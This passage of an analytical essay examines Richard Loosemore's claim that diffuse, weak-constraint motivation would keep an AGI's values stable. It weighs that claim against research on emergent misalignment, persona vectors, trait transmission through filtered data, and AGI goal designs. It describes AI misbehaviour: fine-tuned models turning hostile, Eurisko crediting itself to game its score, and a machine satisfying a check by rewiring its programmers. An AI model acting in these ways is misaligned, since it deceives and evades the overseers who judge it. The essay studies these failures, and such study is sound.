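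Suppose there is also a 5% chance that some shared cause makes all 25 wrong. The probability of bad behaviour rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0004, or about 0.05, more than 130 times higher than before. Adding constraints no longer helps. With 101 of them, the chance of an independent majority error falls below one in a hundred billion, but the total stays at 0.05.

The shared cause also raises each constraint's error rate, from 20% to 24%, but this increase explains little of the result. If 25 *independent* constraints were each wrong 24% of the time, a majority would be wrong only about 0.2% of the time.

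The same limit applies to averages in general. Let each of $n$ constraints have an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and let every pair of errors have correlation $\rho$. The sum of the errors has variance $n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{e}) = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Adding constraints shrinks the second term but not the first, so if $\rho$ is positive the variance never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.1, ten thousand constraints are no more reliable than ten independent ones.

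Constraints in a learning machine can share an error in many ways. A care robot might learn all its privacy constraints in one home, where the residents were too polite to complain. It would then learn to treat silence as consent in every constraint, and even a thousand of them would contain the same mistake.

One LessWrong commenter restated Loosemore's argument as the claim that many constraints would have to go wrong at once, which is unlikely if their errors are uncorrelated. The commenter had little confidence that they are. Loosemore replied that this was exactly where they disagreed. He said that the constraints in such systems are extremely independent of one another, and that the system does all it can to make its concepts consistent. But he gave no reason to expect the constraints' errors to be independent as well.

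His two descriptions of the constraints also conflict. In 2011 he described them as reinforcing one another, and in 2015 as independent. He may have meant that errors arise independently and the other constraints then correct them. That would work well while most constraints are right, since 60 correct constraints out of 100 may bring the other 40 into line. But relaxation makes constraints agree whether or not they are right, so if only 40 are right, it may eliminate those. The gas is a poor comparison because its molecules hardly affect one another between collisions. When a gas cools enough for their attraction to matter, it can condense into a liquid, which is a sudden change in the whole system.

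### An attractor that can move

There is a good case that an attractor can prevent drift. Let $x_t$ be the distance between a machine's motives on day $t$ and its original ones, and suppose that each day's experience pushes them by a random amount with a typical size of 1. If nothing pulls them back, the typical distance after 1,000 days is $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32. If an attractor removes a tenth of the distance each day, then

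$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the day's random push. The typical distance now levels off at $1/\sqrt{1-0.81}$, or about 2.3, and stays there however long the machine runs.

This calculation assumes that the attractor stays in place, but its position depends on the constraints, and a machine that learns changes its constraints. In the four-unit duck-rabbit network, the duck has the lower energy, −1.4 against −1.2. If learning reduces the beak unit's bias from 0.6 to 0.3, the duck's energy rises to −1.1 and the rabbit becomes the lower-energy state, even though nothing has disturbed the units themselves.

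Changing one bias would matter much less in a large network, but a lifetime of learning changes a great many. Suppose learning moves the attractor by a random amount, typically 0.1 units, each day. After 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the attractor will typically be 10 units from where it began, and the motives will have followed it. The motives' return to the attractor doesn't show that learning leaves it in place, so Loosemore needs another reason to think it does.

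He separately argues that motivation would stay stable through self-redesign because an empathic machine would want its successor to be empathic. His opponents reason the same way about machines with bad goals. One LessWrong critic argued that an agent judges any proposed change by its present goals, so a more capable agent would take more precautions against having them altered. Both arguments concern what the machine would want, but if it is a complex system, it would have the same difficulty as its makers in deriving the effects of changed constraints. It would have to build new versions of itself and test them. If each redesign had a 99.9% chance of preserving its motives, and nothing corrected the failures, the motives would have about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 redesigns.

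Loosemore's argument about cosmic rays is stronger. If 800 of 1,000 equal constraints favour helping someone and 200 oppose it, reversing any ten of them reduces the margin from 600 to 580 at worst. Random damage is also very unlikely to assemble a new motive. But a person can become dangerous by losing a restraint, without gaining a motive. Frontotemporal dementia, which damages the front and sides of the brain, often reduces people's empathy. It destroys far more tissue than a cosmic ray could, but it shows that damage to particular regions can change a person's character without building anything new.

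Stability would also make bad motives harder to correct. Hopfield's memory networks settle into the mirror image of a stored state as readily as into the state itself, because reversing every unit doesn't change which units match. Similarly, callous motives could support one another as firmly as kind ones, so the machine has to start with good motives.

### Predicting what nobody can derive

Loosemore's confidence in this stability is hard to reconcile with his argument about complexity. He held that nobody can derive a mind's global behaviour from the rules of its parts. But keeping the same motives for a lifetime is global behaviour, and he predicted it because the constraints are weak, numerous and mutually reinforcing, which are facts about the parts. If this inference is sound, people can derive at least one global property of a mind, the one that matters most for safety, and a designer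 could aim for it, as Yudkowsky and Wilson wanted to do. If not, he has lost his main reason for expecting stability.

The gas comparison makes the conflict worse, because a gas is not complex in Loosemore's sense. A motivation system whose constraints averaged out the same way would not be complex either.

Loosemore took both positions in the 2015 discussion. While explaining the gas comparison, he said that engineers could guarantee that the influence of a small group of constraints shrinks to zero. Later he told the same commenter that the drawback of a system made entirely of weak constraints is that nobody can mathematically guarantee it will behave correctly. He said such a system might be far more reliable than any that permits such a guarantee, but perhaps nobody could ever prove this, beyond some general remarks about large ensembles.

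The second position is much easier to defend. People often have good evidence that something is reliable before they can explain why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Loosemore could say that the case for stability rests on observation, and that averaging only suggests where to look. This would fit his demand that AI become an experimental science. He proposed to raise an AGI from infancy to adulthood, keep its motives aligned with human ones throughout, and watch for deviations.

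Observation can justify only limited confidence, however. Suppose that 300 prototypes complete their trials and none turns against people. If the true failure rate were 1%, a clean record would still occur about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, researchers would need about three million clean trials. The trials also provide evidence only about similar conditions. A prototype that its makers can switch off has never been in the situation they fear, where they no longer can. Yudkowsky's smiling faces example had the same problem.

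Loosemore had a far larger sample in the human population, but people do change their values. They join and leave religions, adopt violent causes and renounce them, and sometimes stop caring about people they once loved. On LessWrong, one of Loosemore's defenders cited a well-known AI safety researcher's loss of his Christian faith as evidence that natural minds do not guard fixed goals. This was a reasonable objection to the critics' picture of an agent that never changes its goals, but it also counts against the claim that a mind built like ours would not drift. A critic replied that only lower-level goals change in such cases, but conceded that humans may have no fixed highest-level goals.

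The evidence from humans also comes from people who live among others of roughly equal power and cannot rewrite their own brains. Neighbours, employers and laws usually discourage someone tempted to abandon his principles, so some of the stability we observe in people could come from their surroundings. An AGI able to redesign itself might have none of these checks.

Loosemore did not want to copy people exactly. He thought that the selfish and aggressive modules had evolved to help our species fight its way to dominance, and that a machine without them would be an "altruistic saint". But if motives stabilize one another, removing some changes what stabilizes the rest. Anger, for example, may be part of what makes people defend a victim. We have observed stability only in the whole human set of motives, including the ones he wanted to remove. Making his AGI more like a human would therefore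 give us more evidence that its motives would last, but less reason to call them safe.

### Knowing what the makers meant

The LessWrong discussion was mostly about a different argument, made in the 2014 paper, that a machine aware of its own fallibility would not insist on a plan its makers reject. Loosemore's example was a machine that tries to make people happy by putting them all on a dopamine drip. In the 2015 version, Loosemore added that a machine able to ignore such overwhelming evidence of a mistake would presumably have done so many times before. It would have kept misjudging the world as it developed and would never have become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

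Loosemore also proposed a safeguard, which he called checking code. It would compare the machine's plans with what the programmers said they intended, and stop the machine if they did not match. Yudkowsky had considered something similar and thought it a good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why it would rewire anyone before checking whether they approved. This is a good answer if the check covers every action. But a check that covers every action, and that the machine cannot satisfy in an unintended way, is an explicit rule whose wording matters a great deal.

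Loosemore saw the checks as a step towards his own design. Developers already add sanity checks to their programs, and he imagined adding more until the checks alone determined what the system did. At that point the system would be a swarm, in which every thought is constrained by everything else the machine knows.

The first commenter thought Loosemore had missed the point. He argued that if programmers tried to define benevolence but wrote a slightly different rule, B001, a superintelligent machine would pursue B001 with all its intelligence. It might realise that its makers wanted B002, but it would have no reason to switch, because they had programmed it to maximise B001. Loosemore replied that he had used "benevolence" in its ordinary human sense, and that the commenter was repeating the standard argument his essay had refuted. Another participant accused Loosemore of equivocating between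 the ordinary sense and the programmed one. The first commenter then asked what would happen if the builders got the intelligence entirely right but the friendliness only 90% right.

A critic in another discussion of the paper reversed the example, arguing that if a programming error turned an intended killer robot into a pacifist, nobody would expect it to start killing when it learned what its designers had wanted. Others on the forum pointed out that humans can work out what evolution "designed" sex for, and many use contraception anyway.

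These objections are right that understanding an intention does not supply a motive to carry it out. Loosemore's best defence came from a participant who noticed that the two sides were imagining different machines. The critics assumed a separate goal system, which can be unaffected by knowledge elsewhere in the machine, while Loosemore assumed a uniform system in which knowledge and motivation work through the same constraints. There, the knowledge that the programmers would hate a plan could itself count against the plan, without an extra component to link that knowledge to motivation.

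But a machine can use its knowledge of what people want either to help or to harm them. A swindler uses what he knows about his victim's wishes to cheat him. For the machine to act well, its knowledge of people's wishes has to push it towards fulfilling them, and someone has to build or train that connection. A diffuse system may contain thousands of these connections instead of one, which makes it less vulnerable to a single faulty one, but someone still has to build or train them.

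Loosemore and one commenter also disagreed about whether human values provide a definite answer for relaxation to settle on. The commenter listed ways a weak-constraint machine might go wrong, such as sterilising people to prevent inherited disease. Loosemore answered that thousands of constraints would have to fail independently at once. The commenter replied that they always "fail" in this sense, because people disagree about almost every moral question, and some intelligent people have reached each of the conclusions on the list. Loosemore compared the process to vision, where a thousand clues in a scene settle into one interpretation that nearly all of them support. The commenter objected that a scene has a correct interpretation, whereas there may be no correct answer to what counts as friendly. The commenter also described the world market as a system of seven billion independent nodes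 with their own constraints, and asked whether anyone would call it friendly.

Loosemore could fairly say that a machine doesn't need to resolve every moral disagreement to avoid mass sterilisation, which most people oppose. But the vision example shows only that many weak constraints can settle on one answer when something outside the system makes that answer right.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

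In 2015 Loosemore also cited deep learning's surprising success as an example of weak constraints working better than any theory could guarantee. Large trained networks differ from the machine he proposed, but their dispositions are spread over billions of parameters, and nobody wrote them down as goals. If spreading values out were enough to keep them stable, these networks should be hard to corrupt.

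Experiments with fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished network further on a smaller set of examples, suggest that diffuse motivation may not stay stable. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that when they fine-tuned language models to write insecure computer code, the models also began to give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that others have since produced it by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice, and even answers that express unpopular tastes in art and music. It has also followed from reinforcement learning in which a model learned to exploit flaws in its scoring.

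This resembles the shared cause in the calculation with 25 constraints. Gradient descent computes every parameter's change from the same error, so a narrow set of examples can shift a great many parameters in a coordinated way, even if each change is tiny and no single part of the network is faulty.

The size of the effect varies a good deal. Li and colleagues trained one model with 32 billion parameters on bad medical advice and tested it on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had used. It gave coherent but misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. That such answers were rare gives some support to Loosemore's view that diffuse systems resist wholesale change, but this failure rate would still be unacceptable in a powerful machine.

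Li and colleagues also investigated which questions brought out the bad behaviour. They collected 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and measured how far each was from the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal representations. They then fine-tuned the model and had another AI score how evil its answers were, from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, where −1 means the closer group of questions always got the worse answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero.

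They conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, strongest near the training data and weaker further away. The correlation makes prediction look easier than it is, because it compares average scores for groups of up to 20 questions and uses the network layer where the relationship was strongest. For three of the four datasets, the closer questions were also more open-ended, which may explain part of the pattern. But the effect was clear across many layers, and it also appeared with insecure code, where open-endedness could not explain it.

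If this is right, engineers can partly foresee how a diffuse system's behaviour will change, which counts against the strongest form of Loosemore's complexity argument. It also counts against his stability claim, because the same experiments show behaviour moving predictably away from where it started.

Li and colleagues appended random tokens to the eight questions, which left their meaning almost unchanged, but the scores for different versions of the same question still varied widely. The average spread was between 51 and 75 points on the 100-point scale, depending on the model. This shows that a network with billions of parameters need not average out a small disturbance. Ordinary models may be less erratic, however, because the ones tested had already been through harmful fine-tuning.

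### Follow-up studies and the return to good behaviour

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a corrupted model returns to its original behaviour. The experimenters misaligned models by narrow fine-tuning, then trained them on well-behaved examples. A few good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, as one would expect if the original behaviour were a strong attractor, but this quick recovery depended largely on differences in response length. When the experimenters evened out the lengths and kept the meaning, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly, and the behaviour followed the latest training data instead of returning to a fixed point.

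The study treats this as a sign that emergent misalignment is brittle and sensitive to superficial features of the data. Li and colleagues similarly found that misalignment fell by 52.5% on average when they rewrote training examples in a different format, such as turning medical advice into computer code with the same content. Neither result is very reassuring for someone who wants stable motives, because if the format or length of an example can determine whether a model's values change, it will be hard to know which training examples are dangerous.

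Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether the broad misbehaviour depended on how training proceeded. They varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset, looking for a version of the model that learned the task equally well but behaved better in general, and found no strong example. They could partly predict the later alignment scores from how the model represented the test questions before the narrow training, which agrees with the findings about distance.

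Researchers also disagree about how to measure the phenomenon. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions, and may reflect a loss of ability rather than a change in values. Two models with similar rates may misbehave in different ways, and a low overall rate can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. Anyone who monitored a growing AGI for deviations, as Loosemore proposed, would need to track many behaviours separately.

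Monitoring what the machine learns from may not be enough either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 911. The remaining sequences would have looked harmless to a person reading them, but training on them could still make another model misaligned.

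### One direction for a diffuse trait

A trait can be spread over many parts of a network and still be represented by a single vector. In 2025 Chen and colleagues computed what they called persona vectors. They recorded a model's internal activity under an instruction to be evil and under an instruction to be kind, then subtracted the second average from the first. If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), the vector would be (2, −1). A response with activity (2, 1) would then score 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, and one with activity (1, 3) would score 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1, so the first lies further in the evil direction. Real models have thousands of such numbers. Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning could shift a model's persona broadly, and they used these shifts to explain emergent misalignment.

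It would be uncomfortable for Loosemore if one direction controlled a trait, because a push along that direction would change the trait throughout the network, even though no single unit contains the trait. But such directions could also help engineers detect and reverse the change. When Li and colleagues removed the activity along the misalignment direction found in the model trained on bad medical advice, that model's rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.48% to 1.30%.

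The misalignment direction does not seem to be universal. Li and colleagues compared the directions of models trained on different datasets, using a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The models trained on medical and financial advice had similar directions (0.77), but those trained on medical advice and insecure code had nearly unrelated ones (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment to 15.28%. Applying one standard correction to every model could therefore make some of them more misaligned.

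They also dispute the idea that fine-tuning gives a model an evil persona. The fine-tuned models behaved worse on questions closer to the training data, but models that were simply instructed to be evil did not, on average. Results varied widely between models, though. For one of the four, the correlation was −0.66 under the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning. The persona explanation looks incomplete, but this comparison does not refute it.

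Other researchers claim that diffuse values become more orderly as networks grow. In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to the answers. Larger models chose more consistently, and the function fitted their choices better. If this holds up, it partly supports Loosemore, who expected a diffuse system to settle into a coherent set of motives. It also suggests that a system without written goals may come to behave as if it had a utility function that nobody chose. Critics have questioned whether these forced choices reveal values. A model that has to pick A or B will pick one even if it has no preference, and its answer may depend on the wording or the order of the options. Consistency across many questions is harder to dismiss, but a model might still act differently when carrying out a task than its answers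 suggest.

### What a swarm might do differently

Loosemore could object that none of these networks is a swarm. Most do not work by relaxation, none has a separate population of motivational agents to anchor its thinking, and their parameters usually stay fixed during use. The experiments therefore do not directly test the attractor he described.

The more important difference is that fine-tuning changes a network's parameters from outside, whatever its present dispositions are, whereas the motives in Loosemore's machine would influence how it interpreted new experience. If someone showed it thousands of pieces of insecure code, it might recognise them as harmful, wonder why anyone wanted more of them, and learn how such code works without becoming more willing to write it, just as people can study fraud without becoming fraudsters. This is a reason to expect his design to be more stable,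 though nobody can check it until someone builds one.

Diffuse motivation would not protect the machine from a person who could alter its constraints directly. It also would not remove the problem of shared errors unless the constraints came from independent sources, and Loosemore never explained where they would come from. The machine's resistance to change would extend to good lessons too. If the builders discovered that they had given it slightly wrong motives, it would interpret their corrections in the light of those motives and might return to its earlier state.

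## How AGI theorists received the argument and what goal systems they built

Other AGI theorists also wanted machines with lasting motives, but their published designs kept explicit goals of some kind. Several agreed with part of what Loosemore said about complexity, goals or human-like minds, usually for their own reasons. They argued with him mainly by email and seem to have rarely answered him in print.

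### A chapter among the designs

In their introduction to the 2007 volume, Wang and Goertzel review the workshop's purpose, explain what they mean by AGI, answer common doubts about it, discuss what the field should do next and summarize the other chapters, including Loosemore's. His challenge differed from the common doubts they answer because he wanted to build an AGI but thought his colleagues were going about it the wrong way. Nothing in the introduction's abstract suggests that the editors made his challenge a theme of the book, though the abstract is thin evidence of what they thought of it.

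Goertzel's preface to his book with Wang shows more clearly what he valued. He was struck by the "significant movement toward practical realization" since the book's predecessor, most of which dated from 2002 and 2003. His examples were new results from Novamente, a chapter comparing four designs, and papers that connected the mathematics of information with near-term designs. He did not mention Loosemore's chapter. Loosemore had no design to compare and doubted that this kind of progress would ever produce a general intelligence.

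One of the Novamente papers shows where the two men differed. The experimenters taught the system to play fetch in a simulated world by repeatedly rewarding it for partial success. They used its probabilistic logic with some simple pattern-finding, and left out its evolutionary learning and its method of allocating attention, to see what the logic could do alone. Testing one component at a time is normal engineering, but Loosemore expected the trouble to come from interactions among components, most of which this experiment removed.

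In June 2007, Wang gave a talk in Shanghai that described 13 AGI projects, but not Loosemore's work. Wang had chosen projects that were clearly aimed at AGI, still very active and well documented. He also said that complete AGI research normally includes a theory of intelligence, a formal model of that theory and a program that implements it. Loosemore had published parts of a theory but no formal model or program, so he would not have qualified even if Wang had agreed with him.

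### Explicit goals in Novamente and OpenCog

Goertzel already accepted that minds are complex, and one of his early books opens with a section called "Psychology versus Complex Systems Science". In the 2007 volume, he described Novamente's focused thinking as an oscillation between two kinds of process. Roughly, one combines what the system knows into something new, and the other works back from an idea to what could produce it. He expected the system's model of itself to emerge as an attractor of this oscillation rather than be programmed directly.

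Goertzel had long defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, which strictly separates a goal from the methods for achieving it. In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he said he found this separation very useful and was using it to guide his AGI work. Loosemore's swarm does not allow this separation because motives and thoughts work through the same constraints.

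But Goertzel was not entirely comfortable with the separation. He told Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, that reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would be a stupid goal, even for a machine that could achieve it. Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by the standard of Goertzel's own goals. Goertzel later said that if someone built a superintelligence to calculate the digits of pi, contact with the real world would very likely subvert that goal. This is close to the view that a written goal would not govern a complex mind, but Goertzel offered it as an intuition and kept designing machines with written goals.

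*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) gives his advice on how to do so. One of the nine measures is to build stable goal systems dominated by a hierarchy. Goertzel and Pitt were already doing this in OpenCog, an open-source project that grew out of Novamente. The designers give the machine one or more top goals. The machine uses its own intelligence to derive subgoals, perhaps with help from teachers or programmers, and spends a significant part of its activity on them. The rest can be "spontaneous", which is useful when no route to a goal is clear. Goertzel and Pitt suggested the machine could check this spontaneous behaviour for harmful effects on its goal system.

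This resembles a goal stack, except that Goertzel and Pitt also wanted the top goals to include better understanding the other top goals and how they relate. A machine that recognises a conflict between two goals can look for a balance instead of switching back and forth between them. Suppose a game character needs both energy and company, and the charger is ten minutes' walk from the other players. If it always serves the more urgent need, the other need may become more urgent after only a minute in either place, and the character would then spend 10 of every 11 minutes walking. If it plans for both needs and stays an hour in each place, it walks for only 10 of every 70 minutes.

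Giving a machine the goal of understanding its own goals also partly answers Loosemore's complaint that nobody can say what "Improve Thyself" means. The goal can start out vague if the machine's task includes working out its meaning. But the machine still needs some standard for deciding which new interpretation is an improvement, and Goertzel and Pitt did not supply one.

They also recommended placing each goal in a network of related concepts, which would shape its meaning and make it harder to remove. For example, if the statement "help people" supplies 4 of the 10 units of influence that favour helping, and linked concepts such as comfort and trust supply the other 6, then deleting the statement leaves those 6 in place. The linked concepts work much like Loosemore's weak constraints, so an OpenCog machine would rely partly on diffuse motivation to keep its explicit goals stable. This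 would also make it harder for engineers to remove a goal they had included by mistake.

Goertzel and Pitt disagreed with Loosemore most clearly about copying people. In humans, they wrote, a "goal" is only a useful description. People adopt goals and drop them, pursue several that conflict, and are often wrong about which ones they are pursuing. Goertzel and Pitt thought an AGI should have a more precise notion of a goal, for three reasons:

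- Humans are often unethical, especially when they have great power and nobody oversees them.
- Nobody can easily predict what greater intelligence or a different body would do to a human-like system of motives.
- Human empathy grows out of bodily experience, such as an infant's contact with its parents, that a robot or a game character would not have.

The first reason has less force against Loosemore, who wanted to leave out the selfish and aggressive modules. The third is harder for him to answer, because copying the organisation of human motives might still not produce human empathy. The second applies equally to OpenCog, since nobody knows how greater intelligence would affect its goal system either. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged the main counterargument, that human brains are known to support at least moderately ethical behaviour.

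They also conceded that explicit goals guarantee nothing, because other processes might make the machine act against them, depending on how the goal system fits into the whole. They did not expect anyone to achieve a provably Friendly AI. This position is very close to Loosemore's corollary about guarantees, but they concluded that designers should use precise goals to improve the odds. Their review of earlier positions covers Yudkowsky, Omohundro and several others but leaves out Loosemore, although Goertzel published a paper with him that year.

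OpenCog also came fairly close to the experiments on motivation that Loosemore had proposed in October 2005. Its game characters had a motivation system based on the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory, with demands for energy, certainty (which encourages exploration) and company. Goertzel and Pitt wanted to learn how these demands interact and influence behaviour, and said it remained to be seen whether general principles would emerge. However, they had not chosen the demands to make the characters friendly, so the work could show how motives compete but did not test whether good motives last.

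### Conflicting goals in NARS

Wang's system, NARS, is a reasoning program for a machine that never has enough knowledge or time. In 2007, Wang described its method as combining "justifiable micro steps into macro behaviors". Loosemore distrusted this kind of design because each step can be justified without anyone knowing what overall behavior the steps will produce.

In his paper on motivation for the 2012 AGI conference, Pei Wang argued that an AGI should always hold many separately specified goals. Some are exact and fully achievable, while others are vague and only partly achievable but still influence decisions. The goals often conflict, so the machine has to compromise. It derives new goals from the ones people give it, according to its experience. It lacks the resources to consider every goal at each decision or to remember where every goal came from.

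This differs from a goal stack. The person sending a parcel fetched tape to wrap it and would have stopped looking for tape if the parcel no longer needed sending, but a machine that has lost the record of why it needed tape may go on collecting it.

Limited resources can also change what the machine does with the goals it remembers. Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to vacuum while a baby sleeps. Its goal of tidiness adds 0.6 in favour, saving the battery subtracts 0.3, and keeping quiet subtracts 0.5. NARS calculates differently, but simple addition illustrates the problem. If the robot considers all three goals, the total is −0.2 and it waits. If it has time to consider only the first two, the total is 0.3, so it vacuums and wakes the baby even though nothing is wrong with its goals.

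Wang accepted Omohundro's prediction that such machines would probably develop goals such as acquiring resources. He thought the prediction was incomplete, because people also have goals that would be dangerous if pursued at all costs, and they usually don't pursue them that way. He proposed keeping any such goal from becoming dominant rather than preventing it from forming. In the example, if repeated success raises the weight of tidiness from 0.6 to 0.9, the robot will vacuum even when it considers all three goals. Something has to keep the weights in proportion as the machine's experience constantly changes them.

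Like Loosemore, Wang relied on many influences that can override one another, and he did not believe that anyone could guarantee a goal system's behaviour. But he kept goals as explicit items. From 2011 Loosemore argued that a good set of motives would remain stable, but Wang thought an intelligent system's goals inevitably change with experience. He did not think this was necessarily bad, because human nature grew out of animal nature and departed from it. Humans may be glad of that change, but they are its result, whereas an AGI's goals could grow away from those of its makers.

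A commenter on LessWrong objected that a formally defined goal is always exact, and that only people's descriptions of it can be vague. That is true of a goal such as keeping a stored number above 50, but less helpful for a goal expressed in concepts the machine has learned. Wang was arguing mainly with Yudkowsky and Omohundro over AI ethics, so the paper shows partial agreement with Loosemore, not a reply to him.

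### Moral emotions a machine cannot edit

Mark Waser, another AGI theorist, thought that a machine needed a self with its own intentions and that safety depended on designing this self well. He set out his plan in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (Waser, 2014), which he wrote for the same symposium as Loosemore's paper on the maverick nanny. A "seed" is a machine that starts with just enough ability to learn the rest.

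Waser combined a designed purpose with designed emotions. The purpose was to suppress or regulate selfishness and make cooperative social life possible, which is how the psychologist Jonathan Haidt defines the function of morality. The emotions would support this purpose and could override the machine's calculations. The machine would be unable to modify them, just as people cannot simply switch off guilt and shame.

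His evidence that total self-modification is dangerous came from Eurisko, Lenat's program that rewrote its own rules of thumb. One new rule quickly earned nearly the highest possible score. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any ordinary safeguard, so Lenat put a small part of the code where the program could not change it.

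Waser also proposed a moral utility function that would score an action by how it affects other individuals' pursuit of goals that almost everyone shares, such as survival, self-improvement and community. He thought consequences were what ultimately mattered, but that nobody can predict them reliably, so a machine should often follow rules based on the average effects of an action. Suppose that in 100 cases of lying, 20 helped others by 5 points each and 80 hurt them by 3 points each. The average is (100 − 240)/100 = −1.4, so the machine would have a rule against lying. It would then have reason to distrust a calculation that a particular lie would score +2, since liars often bias such calculations in their own favour.

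Waser agreed with Loosemore on several points. He opposed Yudkowsky's plan for a single top goal because something might supplant it and because he thought its lack of diversity was dangerous. He doubted that there were nearly as many *stable* kinds of mind as Yudkowsky supposed, and wrote that the number of nearby attractors that might pull a design off course was what mattered. He wanted an AGI's self to be fairly human-like because people know that region of possible minds best. This is a better argument for copying humans than the fact that seven billion of them exist, because it concerns what designers can learn about the dangers around a design.

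However, Waser fixed some motives instead of leaving them to a network that settles by itself. He also added an explicit utility function, which Loosemore rejected. Fixed emotions, like fixed goals, depend on learned concepts, because guilt restrains a machine only if the machine recognises that it has done harm.

Waser did not list Loosemore among his references, though he knew the argument well. He was the AGI list subscriber who thought that moderate changes to Novamente would address Loosemore's complaints. In the same message he wrote that Goertzel and Loosemore understood each other's positions fairly well but disagreed about assumptions that neither could prove. He added that they seemed more interested in being different than in working together.

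### Agreement about the intelligence explosion

Goertzel and Loosemore later wrote "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable" (2012) together. They argued that once someone builds a machine with roughly human-level general intelligence, a rapid succession of more intelligent machines will very likely follow. They considered objections and found them unconvincing.

The two men could agree on this because the claim assumes the first AGI already exists and concerns what happens next. They did not have to settle how anyone should build that AGI or whether it would have explicit goals.

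Loosemore's argument about complexity implies that a machine would have to test each redesign of itself, which could limit the speed of an intelligence explosion. Suppose each version needs a year of experience before its makers can trust it. Ten generations would then take ten years, even if designing each one took only a minute. Fast simulations could shorten the trials only if the simulated world was realistic enough to expose the faults. A machine that skipped the trials could improve faster, but it might lose its original motives.

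Goertzel and Pitt wanted the early stages of self-improvement to go slowly, with people closely involved. Someone who accepted Loosemore's premises would have another reason to want this, since slow progress leaves time for such trials.

### How far the argument travelled

The people who rejected the argument on its merits mostly did so informally. Porter, Wilson, Yudkowsky, the LessWrong critics and Goertzel, who thought an AGI could tune itself, all gave reasons. The blogger who reviewed the 2007 chapter gave one of the more careful assessments. Far fewer formal citations are on record. Goertzel's own proposals entered the literature on AGI risk, where a long survey of possible responses cites his paper with Pitt, but there is little evidence that Loosemore's chapter had comparable influence there.

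It is harder to tell whether theorists who left the argument out of their published papers were indifferent to it. Wang had a good reason to leave Loosemore out of his 2007 talk, and Waser may have had no use for the argument in a short paper. Some theorists already had their own versions of the idea. Goertzel (2014) listed "emergentist" systems as one of four broad types of AGI design, alongside symbolic, hybrid and universalist ones. People can believe in emergence without accepting Loosemore's disconnect, so the popularity of emergence is not evidence that he had persuaded anyone.

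Ill-tempered arguments on the mailing lists probably also reduced Loosemore's audience. But they do not explain why Goertzel chose explicit goals, since he argued with Loosemore at length and was still willing to write a paper with him.

Nobody seems to have carried out the main experiment Loosemore proposed, in which researchers would build and compare about 100 complete cognitive designs a week, and Loosemore reported no results from it. His colleagues kept putting much of their effort into theory and their own designs. In 2012, Wang and Goertzel wrote in their introduction to another collection of papers that the field needed to explore and clarify its foundations.

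Anyone who tried the experiment would have had to measure partial progress towards AGI, and Goertzel noted in his survey that researchers still disagreed about how to do this. He thought human-level AGI might be fairly easy to recognise, for example in a robot that could graduate from university. But all of Loosemore's early designs would have fallen far short of human level, and to learn anything from 100 of them, he would have needed a way to tell which were closer to general intelligence.
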